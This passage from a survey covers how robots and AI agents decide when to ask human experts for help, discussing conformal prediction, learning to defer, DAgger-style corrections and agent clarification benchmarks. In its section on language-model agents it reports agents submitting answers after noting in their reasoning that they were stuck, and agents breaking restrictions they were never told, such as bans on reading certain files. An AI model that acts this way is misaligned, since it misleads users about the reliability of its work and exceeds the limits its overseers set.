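The most specific published results come from BAE Systems. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a network that estimates how far a simulated car is from obstacles. An obstacle within 8 metres requires a manoeuvre. The company generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, and trained the network on half of them. It then trained a second model to learn which conditions went with good and bad performance. This model identified the relevant conditions more than 95% of the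 time. In 90% of trials, it also correctly predicted which of several internal patterns of activity, or "strategies", the network would use.

BAE checked its performance predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. A robot that predicts a 90% chance of success scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so lower is better. BAE converted the score into a "fidelity" figure, which was 80% when it allowed only a few combinations of conditions and 99% with the full detail. The company made all of these measurements itself, in simulation, and the paper gives no figure for how many collisions the warnings would prevent. BAE's software, MindfuL, could also detect environments that a system hadn't been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*.

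A machine that predicts its results well earns a high score of this kind even if the results are bad, as *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) points out. For example, a robot that always predicts failure and always fails earns a perfect Brier score. The paper also warns that a robot usually tests its confidence on its own version of the task, so if that version is wrong, the confidence can look justified when it isn't. CAML responded sensibly to this problem by asking its contractors to specify how they would validate the machines' self-assessments.

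### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options a machine must keep open, so the machine doesn't have to trust the model's confidence as a probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, applied it to robots in a method called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a score. If only one action scores above a cutoff, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

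To set the cutoff, developers might collect 99 test scenes, mark the right option in each, and record the score the model gave it. For a 90% guarantee, they use the tenth-lowest of these scores as the cutoff, which might be 0.2. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55, the metal bowl 0.40 and everything else 0.05, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl the person meant.

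The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 test scenes, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. That score therefore has a 10% chance of being among the lowest ten, so the right option has at least a 90% chance of being on the robot's list. If the person always answers correctly, the robot gets the right option at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, which produces longer lists and asks more often.

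The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the test cases, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Developers who collect their scenes in one kitchen have no guarantee in another with different utensils and habits. The 90% is also an average over all requests. If one request in nine is of a rare kind, the robot could keep the right option for 95% of common requests and only 50% of rare ones and still satisfy the guarantee. The designer has to choose the percentage, and a higher one makes the robot ask more often. With the same 99 scenes, a 99% guarantee would require the lowest recorded score as the cutoff, so the robot would often have several options left.

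### Modelling the expert's errors

The expert's error rate e also varies between cases. Suppose a triage aid misjudges 4% of patients with chest pain and 4% of patients with rashes, while the doctor misjudges 1% of the chest-pain patients and 4% of the rash patients. If a question counts as a loss of 1 and a mistake as a loss of 100, referring a chest-pain patient reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 3 and adds 1 for the question. Referring a rash patient adds the same 1 but doesn't reduce the expected loss from mistakes. A rule based only on the aid's own confidence would refer both.

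In learning to defer, the designer trains the system on the expert's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can estimate where it and the expert each go wrong. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) dates their work to 2018. Training the model together with the rule for deferring also lets the model concentrate on cases the expert handles badly and do less well on those the expert handles well, because it will hand those over.

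Learning to defer helps the machine and its expert perform better together, but it can leave the machine more dependent on the expert. Once a model has learned to leave chest pain cases to doctors, further training does little to improve its own handling of them. Learning to defer also requires records of both the expert's decision and the correct one. A new doctor, or the same doctor at the end of a night shift, may make errors at a different rate than the records show.

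It is also hard to train. The true measure of error jumps between right and wrong, but the usual training methods need one that changes gradually, so researchers optimize a smoother substitute. Many substitutes are proven to lead to the best rule given enough data, but some still fit real data poorly, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* notes. The problem can get worse with several experts. A common approach adds "hand this to expert 1", "hand this to expert 2" and so on to the list of answers that a classifier can give. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) found that, with one such method, the classifier's own accuracy fell from 83.1% with 8 experts to 68.0% with 32. It proposes estimating the right answer and the experts' usefulness separately. When identifying forest types, a classifier trained this way reached 94.1%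 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for one trained alone. Another method in the same comparison ended up handing every case to an expert.

### Requests by the machine and takeovers by the expert

In all of these methods, the machine decides when to ask. An expert who decides when to take over can also catch mistakes the machine makes confidently, as Chernova and Veloso's teacher did, but has to keep watching. If the machine asks for help instead, the expert can do other work between requests. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that a robot that doesn't get the help it needs can become less safe or fail to finish its task.

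Help can also come on a fixed schedule. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. When an expert program made every other move, the learner needed 3,000 practice games to find the best solution, compared with 1,000 when it played alone, because the expert's good moves kept it from positions it needed to explore. Another learner requested a move whenever the estimated value of its own best move fell below a set number. It needed fewer moves than an unaided learner, but did about as well as the one with scheduled help. The study used a very small puzzle and a crude trigger, so it is weak evidence about better-designed requests.

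ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, was an influential attempt to keep a robot from asking for help more than necessary. The robot asked when several trained models disagreed about what to do, which the researchers took as a sign that the situation was unfamiliar, or when it estimated a low chance of completing the task. The designer set a budget for how often the robot could ask, and the software adjusted its thresholds to fit. The budget kept the expert's workload predictable, but the designer had to choose it before seeing how quickly the robot improved.

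Cai and colleagues designed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) to imitate an expert's judgment of when to intervene. The expert first supervises two practice runs and intervenes as needed. AIM uses this record to train a function that scores the expert's actions −1 and the learner's actions +1 when they differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. A further training step spreads high scores back to the moments before a likely mistake, so the learner can ask for help before making it. Without this step, the success rate in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

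The learner asks for help when its proposed action scores above a threshold, and the expert keeps control until the learner and expert would do nearly the same thing. AIM sets the threshold so that 5% of the learner's own recorded situations score above it. The score therefore ranks situations by how much they seem to need help, but it does not estimate p. The designer chooses the 5% without directly accounting for how much a question burdens the expert or how much harm a mistake does.

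Cai and colleagues compared AIM with four other interactive methods on a driving simulator and a simple maze of four rooms. HG-DAgger and PVP rely on an expert who watches throughout. Ensemble-DAgger asks for help when several models disagree by more than a fixed amount. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time, including steps spent only watching. The researchers then tested the learner without the expert.

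| Method | Who starts a takeover | Expert's share of driving steps | Driving success | Expert's share of maze steps | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 45% | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| PVP | Expert | 19% | 62% | 12% | 34% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Learner | 55% | 60% | 36% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| AIM | Learner | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |

In the maze, AIM did better with much less help. In the driving test, its expert controlled a slightly larger share of steps than ThriftyDAgger's, so the improvement there seems to have come from asking at more useful moments. The limit on watching time also put the two expert-triggered methods at a disadvantage, because their learners practised for only 2,000 driving steps in total, while AIM's practised for about 7,700, most of them unsupervised.

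The "expert" in AIM's experiments was a neural network, and no people took part. The network was trained for 20 million steps and succeeded on 84% of its own drives. It never got tired or distracted, and it could take control instantly. A person suddenly asked to take the wheel may need several seconds to understand what is happening, and AIM's results do not include that delay.

### Whether language-model agents ask

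Agents built on language models usually have a tool for sending a question to a person, and the model decides when to use it. According to Trinh and colleagues, tests from 2025 and earlier mostly had a single gap, in the opening request. Each task in their HiL-Bench has three to five gaps, many of which the agent can find only after it starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the tasks. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps in tasks like these.

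The benchmark also penalizes excessive questions. Its score combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, with precision, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, for a combined score of 14.5%.

OpenAI's GPT models tended to form a wrong belief and continue without noticing a gap in their knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the entire task description with "xxxx" and found that some responses noted the missing task and then chose an action anyway. A better estimate of uncertainty would not fix this, because the agent had already identified the problem and did not act on it.

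How often an agent asks also depends on its model and instructions. On 100 incomplete office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues added instructions to two programming agents, including a warning that they would fail if they did not ask. The share of tasks that OpenAI's Codex solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15%, and it responded better to a rule against inferring missing details from existing code.

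Training can also improve the decision to ask. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A final reward for the share of gaps found further encouraged asking. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software engineering tasks.

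Newer models do much better on this benchmark. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench ranking with a score of 79.7. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the original paper, scored 38.3. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved, though the ranking doesn't specify this. Agents in HiL-Bench are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they cannot resolve something themselves, which may account for part of the high scores.

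Other tests from late 2026 show that the problem persists. On information tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. In *iPrefBench* (2026), agents could find some missing details in the user's history but could get others only by asking. The best agent asked about 44.3% of the details that only the user knew, and between 60% and 77% of agents' questions were necessary. Asking more often would not be enough, because many of the questions agents already ask are unnecessary.

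Agents seem especially unlikely to ask about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the researchers left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but respected the restriction in only 4.7% of runs. The low second figure is partly a result of the design, since an agent with no hint that a rule exists has little reason to ask about it. When the researchers made the restriction ambiguous, agents respected it in 46.6% of runs.

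Whether an agent asked for help depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of tasks with missing information in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Nobody answered their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by substituting results from complete versions of the same tasks. They estimated that answers would raise the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a restriction was missing.

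Success rates can also hide failures to ask. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent had to select an item that the user had described unclearly. The model Terra chose the right item 23 times, but in 20 of those cases at least two items still fitted what it knew when it chose. The same was true of 18 of Gemini's 21 correct choices. An evaluation that checked only the result would have counted these correct guesses as evidence of competence.

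### Several agents and one expert

Chow's rule considers one decision at a time and takes the penalty for asking as given. When one person supervises several agents, that penalty depends on what the other agents need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and lack one detail. An agent can ask the manager, search old records, or continue with work that does not depend on that detail.

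Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detail is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask an expert. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it is busy.

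Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each agent separately can always choose the best question for the manager to answer next. For example, it may be better to leave a less urgent question until later if another agent has run out of work. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. They assume that the manager always answers correctly and that the system already has good estimates of the chance that a search will succeed. Because the agents share a manager, an agent that misjudges its own need for help would also delay answers to the others.

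## How expert help is turned into skill

An expert's answer improves one decision, but the learner will need less help later only if its developers use the answer to change its policy. The simplest way is to record an expert doing the job and train the learner to choose the same action in each recorded situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and it is the most basic form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert.

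### Why copying is not enough

Suppose a person records several good laps of a kart-racing game, always staying near the middle of the track. A learner trained on these laps steers almost as well, but drifts slightly left on one bend. The kart is now closer to the edge than the person ever drove, and the recording doesn't show how to get back. This makes the learner more likely to make a second error, which takes the kart even further from the recorded laps. Researchers call this compounding error.

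Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much it can cost. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and ε the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert meets. If each decision can cost between 0 and 1, then

extra cost of copying ≤ T²ε

A longer task makes a first mistake more likely, with a chance of roughly Tε over T decisions, and lets that mistake spoil more decisions, up to T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε mistakes. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100. A task with 100 decisions can't have more than 100 mistakes anyway, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a learner that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time.

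The bound is a worst case, but milder cases are bad too. A learner that gets every decision wrong after its first mistake makes about 37 mistakes in 100 decisions on average, compared with one if its mistakes had no effect on later situations.

### DAgger, step by step

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the expert's advice in the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. In the kart game it works like this:

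1. The expert drives a lap, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner drives the next lap with that policy. The expert indicates the right steering at every moment, but the kart follows the learner.
3. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the second and third steps for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

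If the learner drifts left in one round, the next policy trains on examples of steering back. In an optional variant, the expert controls the kart part of the time in early rounds, for example half the time in the second round and a quarter in the third.

The guarantee for DAgger is

extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The formula comes from handing decisions to the learner one at a time. For example, the learner might make the first 40 decisions and the expert the other 60. If the learner makes the 41st as well, the cost changes only if its choice differs from the expert's. This happens with probability ε and adds at most u. Repeating this for all T decisions gives uTε. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this part of the bound is 1, compared with 100 for plain copying.

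The improvement depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert needs several decisions to repair it and u is 5, the bound rises to 5. If one wrong decision can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than copying's. Also, ε for copying is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, while ε for DAgger is the error rate in situations the learners reached during training. The learners' situations are more varied, so a 1% error rate may be harder to achieve. The theory also requires more rounds for longer tasks.

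Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Extra laps by the human expert didn't improve the cloned policy, because they were nearly all alike. DAgger also used about one lap of data per round, but its kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy therefore had no example to copy when it was right up against an obstacle, and it often got stuck there. DAgger's learner got stuck there too, but the expert gave it the right action, and it learned to get out.

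DAgger improves the learner but doesn't reduce how often it asks for help. The expert labels every situation in every round, so the query rate stays at 100% until the developers stop training.

### When interaction is worth the effort

Copying may not be as bad as the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) penalized learners according to how little probability they gave the expert's action, instead of counting mistakes. The paper proves that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable. This result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that applies one rule throughout the task and can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under those conditions, DAgger-style interaction has no general advantage. In the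 paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make copying relatively worse.

A learner often can't represent its expert exactly. The kart's learner, a simple linear formula applied to a shrunken image, could hardly reproduce everything a human driver does. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied such learners in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Suppose an expert passes obstacles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, arbitrarily. A learner that copies the expert has to reproduce this pattern, but one that estimates the value of each action only needs to know that both sides are fine. Their method, OVI, estimates these values by consulting the expert along the learner's own path. It outperformed both copying and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. They also proved that, in general,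 recorded demonstrations alone can't provide this advantage.

Copying can also be worse than the original bound suggests. Robots choose from continuous ranges of actions, such as steering angles, rather than from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some apparently harmless tasks with continuous actions, the learner's error when it performs the task can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The case for correcting the learner's own mistakes therefore remains strong for robots.

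### Letting the human choose when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts. They expect a car to respond when they turn the wheel, but at least part of the time it follows the learner instead. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people experience this as a delay in the controls and start to overcorrect, which makes their steering a worse example for the learner. Letting a half-trained learner drive a real car is also dangerous.

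In HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, the learner drives until the expert sees it getting into trouble. The expert then takes over completely, steers to safety, and hands control back. The developers add only the expert's recovery to the training data and retrain after each round.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around. Every method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then trained on about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. Its last round produced fewer than 2,000 new actions because the learner had become good enough to avoid dangerous situations. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. DAgger collided once and left the road once, and plain copying collided once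 and left the road six times. The test used only five arrangements of obstacles, so these differences are weak evidence.

The expert's takeovers also helped to set a threshold that a machine could later use to decide when to request help. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the expert stepped in. They set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the learner collided about 12 times as often when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started from those below it.

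Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly. Even a fast operator may not step in until the damage is visible. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) stores the last five seconds of a robot's movements, so the operator can return the robot to a position from before the error grew and start the correction there. Returning to an earlier position works for a robot hand but not for a car in traffic, and it can't repair an object the robot has already broken.

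Human corrections vary in quality, too. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because controlling so many joints at once is hard. *OHP-RL* (2026) points out that a learner that only imitates corrections is limited by how good they are and which situations they cover.

### What different kinds of help provide

An expert can also teach without touching the controls. The main kinds of help differ in how much information they give the learner and what they require of the expert.

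| Kind of help | What the learner gets | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The right action at every moment, but only in situations the expert reaches | The skill and time to do the whole task |
| Correction | A way out of the learner's own mistakes | Constant attention and quick reactions |
| Approval or disapproval | A judgment of what it did, but not what it should have done | An understanding of the goal |
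| Preference | Which of two attempts is better, but not which step made the difference | Time to compare many pairs |
| Explanation | A rule or reason that may cover many situations | The ability to put the skill into words |

Suppose a robot arm makes ten decisions per second. A one-minute demonstration contains 600 examples of what to do, but most may show things the robot can already do. A five-second correction contains only 50, all from a point where the robot was about to fail. A rating of "good" or "bad", or a choice between two attempts, has only two possible answers, so the robot needs many such judgments.

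Demonstrations can take a lot of effort. Waytowich and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that learned to steer from about a hundred hours of human driving. Approval and disapproval are easier to give, since the expert doesn't have to be able to do the task. But people's standards shift. A trainer may praise a robot for merely approaching a door in the first hour and criticize it for the same behaviour in the second.

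When people teach a machine by stating preferences, the machine must do much of the work through practice. In a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compared short clips of a learner's behaviour, and the learner needed about ten million steps of practice in a simulator while they taught it. That much practice is feasible for a video game but not for most physical robots.

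Explanations can save the most effort, provided the machine can apply them. A doctor who tells a triage aid that a certain combination of symptoms is always urgent has dealt with every patient who has those symptoms, whereas a correction deals with only one patient. But much of what experts know is hard to put into words, just as a mechanic can show how tight a bolt should feel more easily than describe it.

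The way the learner asks also affects how much effort the expert spends. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou and Eiben, 2024) notes that when a learner asks about single moments, the expert has to stay ready and work out the context each time. With the paper's method, EARLY, the learner attempts a whole task, measures how badly it predicted the results along the way, and asks for a complete demonstration from a starting point where its predictions were poor. In simulated navigation with a program as the expert, EARLY reached expert-level performance more than 50% faster than four other methods. In a pilot study with 18 people, it also took less of their time and felt less demanding. A complete demonstration contains more actions than an answer about one moment, so the number of requests doesn't reliably show how much work the expert does.

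### Deep TAMER and the Cycle-of-Learning

The US Army Research Laboratory has worked on several of these kinds of help. With the University of Texas at Austin, it developed Deep TAMER (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which learns only from approval and disapproval. People watched a program play the Atari game Bowling and marked its behaviour as good or bad. A neural network learned to predict these marks from the screen image and the program's action, and the program always chose the action with the highest predicted mark.

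A trainer who sees a bad throw takes a moment to respond, and by then the program has done something else. Deep TAMER therefore applies each mark to everything the program did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. It also reuses old marks during training, and it learns to compress the screen image before the trainer arrives, so that the trainer's time isn't spent on that step.

After 15 minutes of feedback, the program played better than people, and often better than its own trainers. Other learning methods had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. A program that copies demonstrations usually can't surpass the person who gave them, but a trainer who gives feedback can recognize a better throw than they could make. The result comes from one simple game, though. The program also doesn't plan ahead, so it depends on the trainer to approve of moves that help later.

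The Army was interested in how quickly people could teach machines. In GovCIO Media's *Talk to the Algorithms*, Garrett Warnell of the laboratory said that people would need to quickly teach their "autonomous teammates" how to behave in new environments. This goal implies a partnership in which people may keep teaching as long as the environments keep changing.

The laboratory's Cycle-of-Learning, which does aim to reduce the human role, has four stages modelled on how people teach each other:

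1. *Demonstration.* A person does the task several times. The machine learns to copy the actions and also estimates what the person is trying to achieve.
2. *Intervention.* The machine does the task, and the person takes over when it is about to fail. The machine learns from the corrections and treats each takeover as a penalty.
3. *Evaluation.* The machine stays in control while the person marks its behaviour as good or bad.
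4. *Independent practice.* The machine continues by trial and error, scoring itself with its estimate of what the person wants.

The cycle starts again with each new task. Waytowich and colleagues suggest three ways to decide when to move on. Two depend on skill: the machine reaches a set level of performance, or its actions have a higher expected value than the person's. The third is to move on when the available human help runs out, regardless of skill.

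The person gives up control in stages, but the attention required of them doesn't fall in the same way. Someone who evaluates a machine's behaviour in the third stage may have to watch as closely as someone who is ready to take over in the second. The fourth stage frees the person but is risky because several goals can explain the same demonstrations. If a pilot flies a drone slowly between trees, the flight alone doesn't show whether the pilot wanted to avoid branches or save the battery. If the machine infers the wrong goal, practice will make it better at pursuing that goal, and nobody will be there to notice. The 2018 paper included no experiments.

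### Four rounds of corrections on eight tasks

The most detailed recent test of learning from takeovers is in *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, October 2026). Of its eight tasks, two were simulated, two used a single fixed robot arm, and four used a wheeled robot with two arms to do household jobs that lasted 83 seconds on average.

Each robot began with a base policy trained on 75 or 100 demonstrations. The researchers then compared two ways of adding 100 more runs to the training data, either as demonstrations or as the robot's own attempts in four rounds of 25. During these attempts, an operator could take over by touching a set of controls that moved along with the robot. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy on the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far, as in HG-DAgger. The table gives the share of attempts that each policy completed without help.

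| Task | Base policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open a fridge and pick up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang up a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare a breakfast bowl | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Put books in a basket | 12% | 52% | 92% |
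| Put popcorn in a microwave | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turn on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Corrections raised the average by 68.3 percentage points and extra demonstrations by 32.7. The real robots made only 25 attempts per policy, and a robot that succeeds 23 times out of 25 could have a true success rate as low as about 74%. But corrections helped more than extra demonstrations on all eight tasks, so the overall result doesn't depend on any one of them.

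Between the first round and the fourth, takeovers per attempt also fell by 63%, and the time the operator spent in control fell by 72%. The remaining takeovers were concentrated in the hard parts of each task. By the fourth round, the robot needed much less help picking up books but still had trouble lifting the basket, which requires both hands. The final policies were also tested without help, so the drop in takeovers reflects real skill and not just more tolerant operators.

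In the two simulated tasks, the researchers also tried collecting all 100 corrected attempts from the original base policy and retraining only once. Success reached 89.2% and 80.0%, compared with 92.8% and 90.0% for four rounds with the policy updated between them. Most of the advantage over extra demonstrations therefore came from correcting the robot's own mistakes, and a smaller part came from correcting the mistakes it made after each update.

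The choice of training data made a bigger difference. When the researchers trained on everything the robot did, including the parts nobody corrected, success on the strawberry task was 10.8%, probably because the robot learned to repeat its own mistakes. On the fridge task, the same approach reached 88.0%, almost as good as using corrections alone. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), average progress on folding a box and hanging up a jacket rose from 7% to 80% over two rounds when the researchers kept whole corrected attempts, compared with 70% when they kept only the takeovers. They had trained the first policy on recordings of people rather than robots, so any footage of the robot may have been useful.

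In a separate study, three operators with different amounts of experience each taught a robot to hang up a mug over three rounds of 25 attempts. The first operator controlled the robot for 16.1% of the time in the first round and 11.8% over all three rounds, the second for 34.6% and 19.9%, and the third for 16.4% and 14.7%. The overall figures include the first round, so they understate the drop. If the rounds were about equally long, the three operators were in control for roughly 10%, 13% and 14% of the last two rounds. The second operator, who had intervened most in the first round, ended up close to the others, while the third operator's share hardly changed. Three people and one task are too few to show how much the result depends on the teacher.

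The tasks stayed the same across all four rounds. The researchers varied the positions of the robot and some objects, but a robot learning to put two books in a basket never had to pack anything else. The study therefore can't show that a robot needing little help with one task will need little with the next. Each new task started with its own demonstrations and another 100 supervised attempts, which would take more than two hours at 83 seconds each.

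Ai and colleagues counted only the time when operators were in control. The operators also had to watch the rest of every attempt, so total human time, which they didn't measure, fell by much less than 72%. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to take over but a program made the corrective movements. This makes the comparison between training methods cleaner, but gives little evidence of how well people would have corrected the robot.

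### Corrections from a program

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to provide most of the demonstrations as well as the corrections. A person demonstrates the task once and divides the recording into stages. The program then finds the same objects in a new camera image, calculates how far they have moved or turned, and adjusts the recorded movements to match. For example, if a cup is 10 centimetres further left, the arm reaches that much further left.

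The assistant provides the remaining demonstrations, and the developers train a learner on them. In later rounds, the assistant and the learner take turns at random. Away from the objects, the assistant's share of the turns falls from 70% in the first round to 49%, 34% and 24% in the next three. Close to an object, where mistakes are more likely, the assistant always takes over. A person watches throughout and steps in only when the attempt is about to fail.

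Easy-IIL cut the share of recorded actions that came from people by a factor of nine to ten compared with three methods in which people did all the teaching, and its average success rates stayed within four percentage points of theirs. Participants also found it much less tiring, rating its workload between 25 and 38 on a scale from 0 to 100 across the four tasks, compared with 57 to 82 for the best of the other methods. Only ten people took part, and five of them did the tasks with a real robot.

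Easy-IIL mostly moves the work of helping from the human to an assistant instead of withdrawing help. The human share is low from the second demonstration onwards, before the learner has been trained, so the learner's progress can't be the cause. The assistant's share then falls on a schedule the designers set in advance, regardless of what the learner can do. The final policy works without either teacher, but so do the policies from the other methods, with about the same success. The benefit of Easy-IIL is that each skill the robot learns takes less human work.

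The learner can outperform the assistant that trains it. In simulation, the assistant succeeded on 91.7% of attempts at one task and 88.9% at the other. A learner trained on 30 demonstrations did slightly worse than the assistant, but one trained on 80 reached 97.8% and 94.4%. The approach requires a task that a simple program can already do fairly well. Shifting a recorded movement works for a cup, which keeps its shape, but would probably fail for a crumpled shirt.

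A program can also keep helping after training. In *Recova* (2026), human takeovers on one task, drawing a mahjong tile, fell from seven of eight attempts to none of seven over four rounds of DAgger. Across its tasks, DAgger raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and automatic recovery skills, which stay on while the robot works, raised it further to 87.5%. The robot still depends on these skills for about ten attempts in every hundred, which a count of human takeovers alone would not show.

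## What can be proved about learning with less and less help

The robots that Ai and colleagues trained needed fewer takeovers after each round of corrections, but a robot that dropped a basket could always try again. A learner whose mistakes are permanent is much harder to test, which is one reason researchers have looked for mathematical proofs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that such a learner cannot, in general, stay safe while relying less and less on an expert, but that it can if the expert's behaviour is regular enough.

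### The goal

In their model, a learner faces T decisions. Each time, it sees a situation and either acts or asks the expert, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying these chances over all T decisions gives the chance of finishing the whole run safely. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its chance and the expert's:

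regret = expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe − learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe

The goal is for both the regret and the query rate to approach zero as T grows.

Most learning theory only requires the average loss per decision to shrink, and that requirement is too weak here. A learner that adds a 0.1% risk to each decision has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely, and almost no chance of getting through a million. To keep the total added risk of a million decisions at 1%, the learner can add a risk of only about one in 100 million to each.

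### Heaven or Hell

The usual theory has a deeper problem, which Plaut and colleagues illustrate in their 2025 paper with an example called "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing shows which is which. The learner can only guess, and it can't learn from a wrong guess because it never gets another chance.

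Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming either that the learner can always return to where it was or that it starts afresh after each attempt, as in a video game. A subtler approach is to judge the learner only by how well it does from its current position. By that standard, a learner in Hell is performing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed to do well by this standard in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they come across, because they explore at random.

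An expert can say which action leads to Heaven, but each answer covers only one situation, so the learner also needs a way to apply the answer to situations it hasn't asked about.

### Why similarity is not enough

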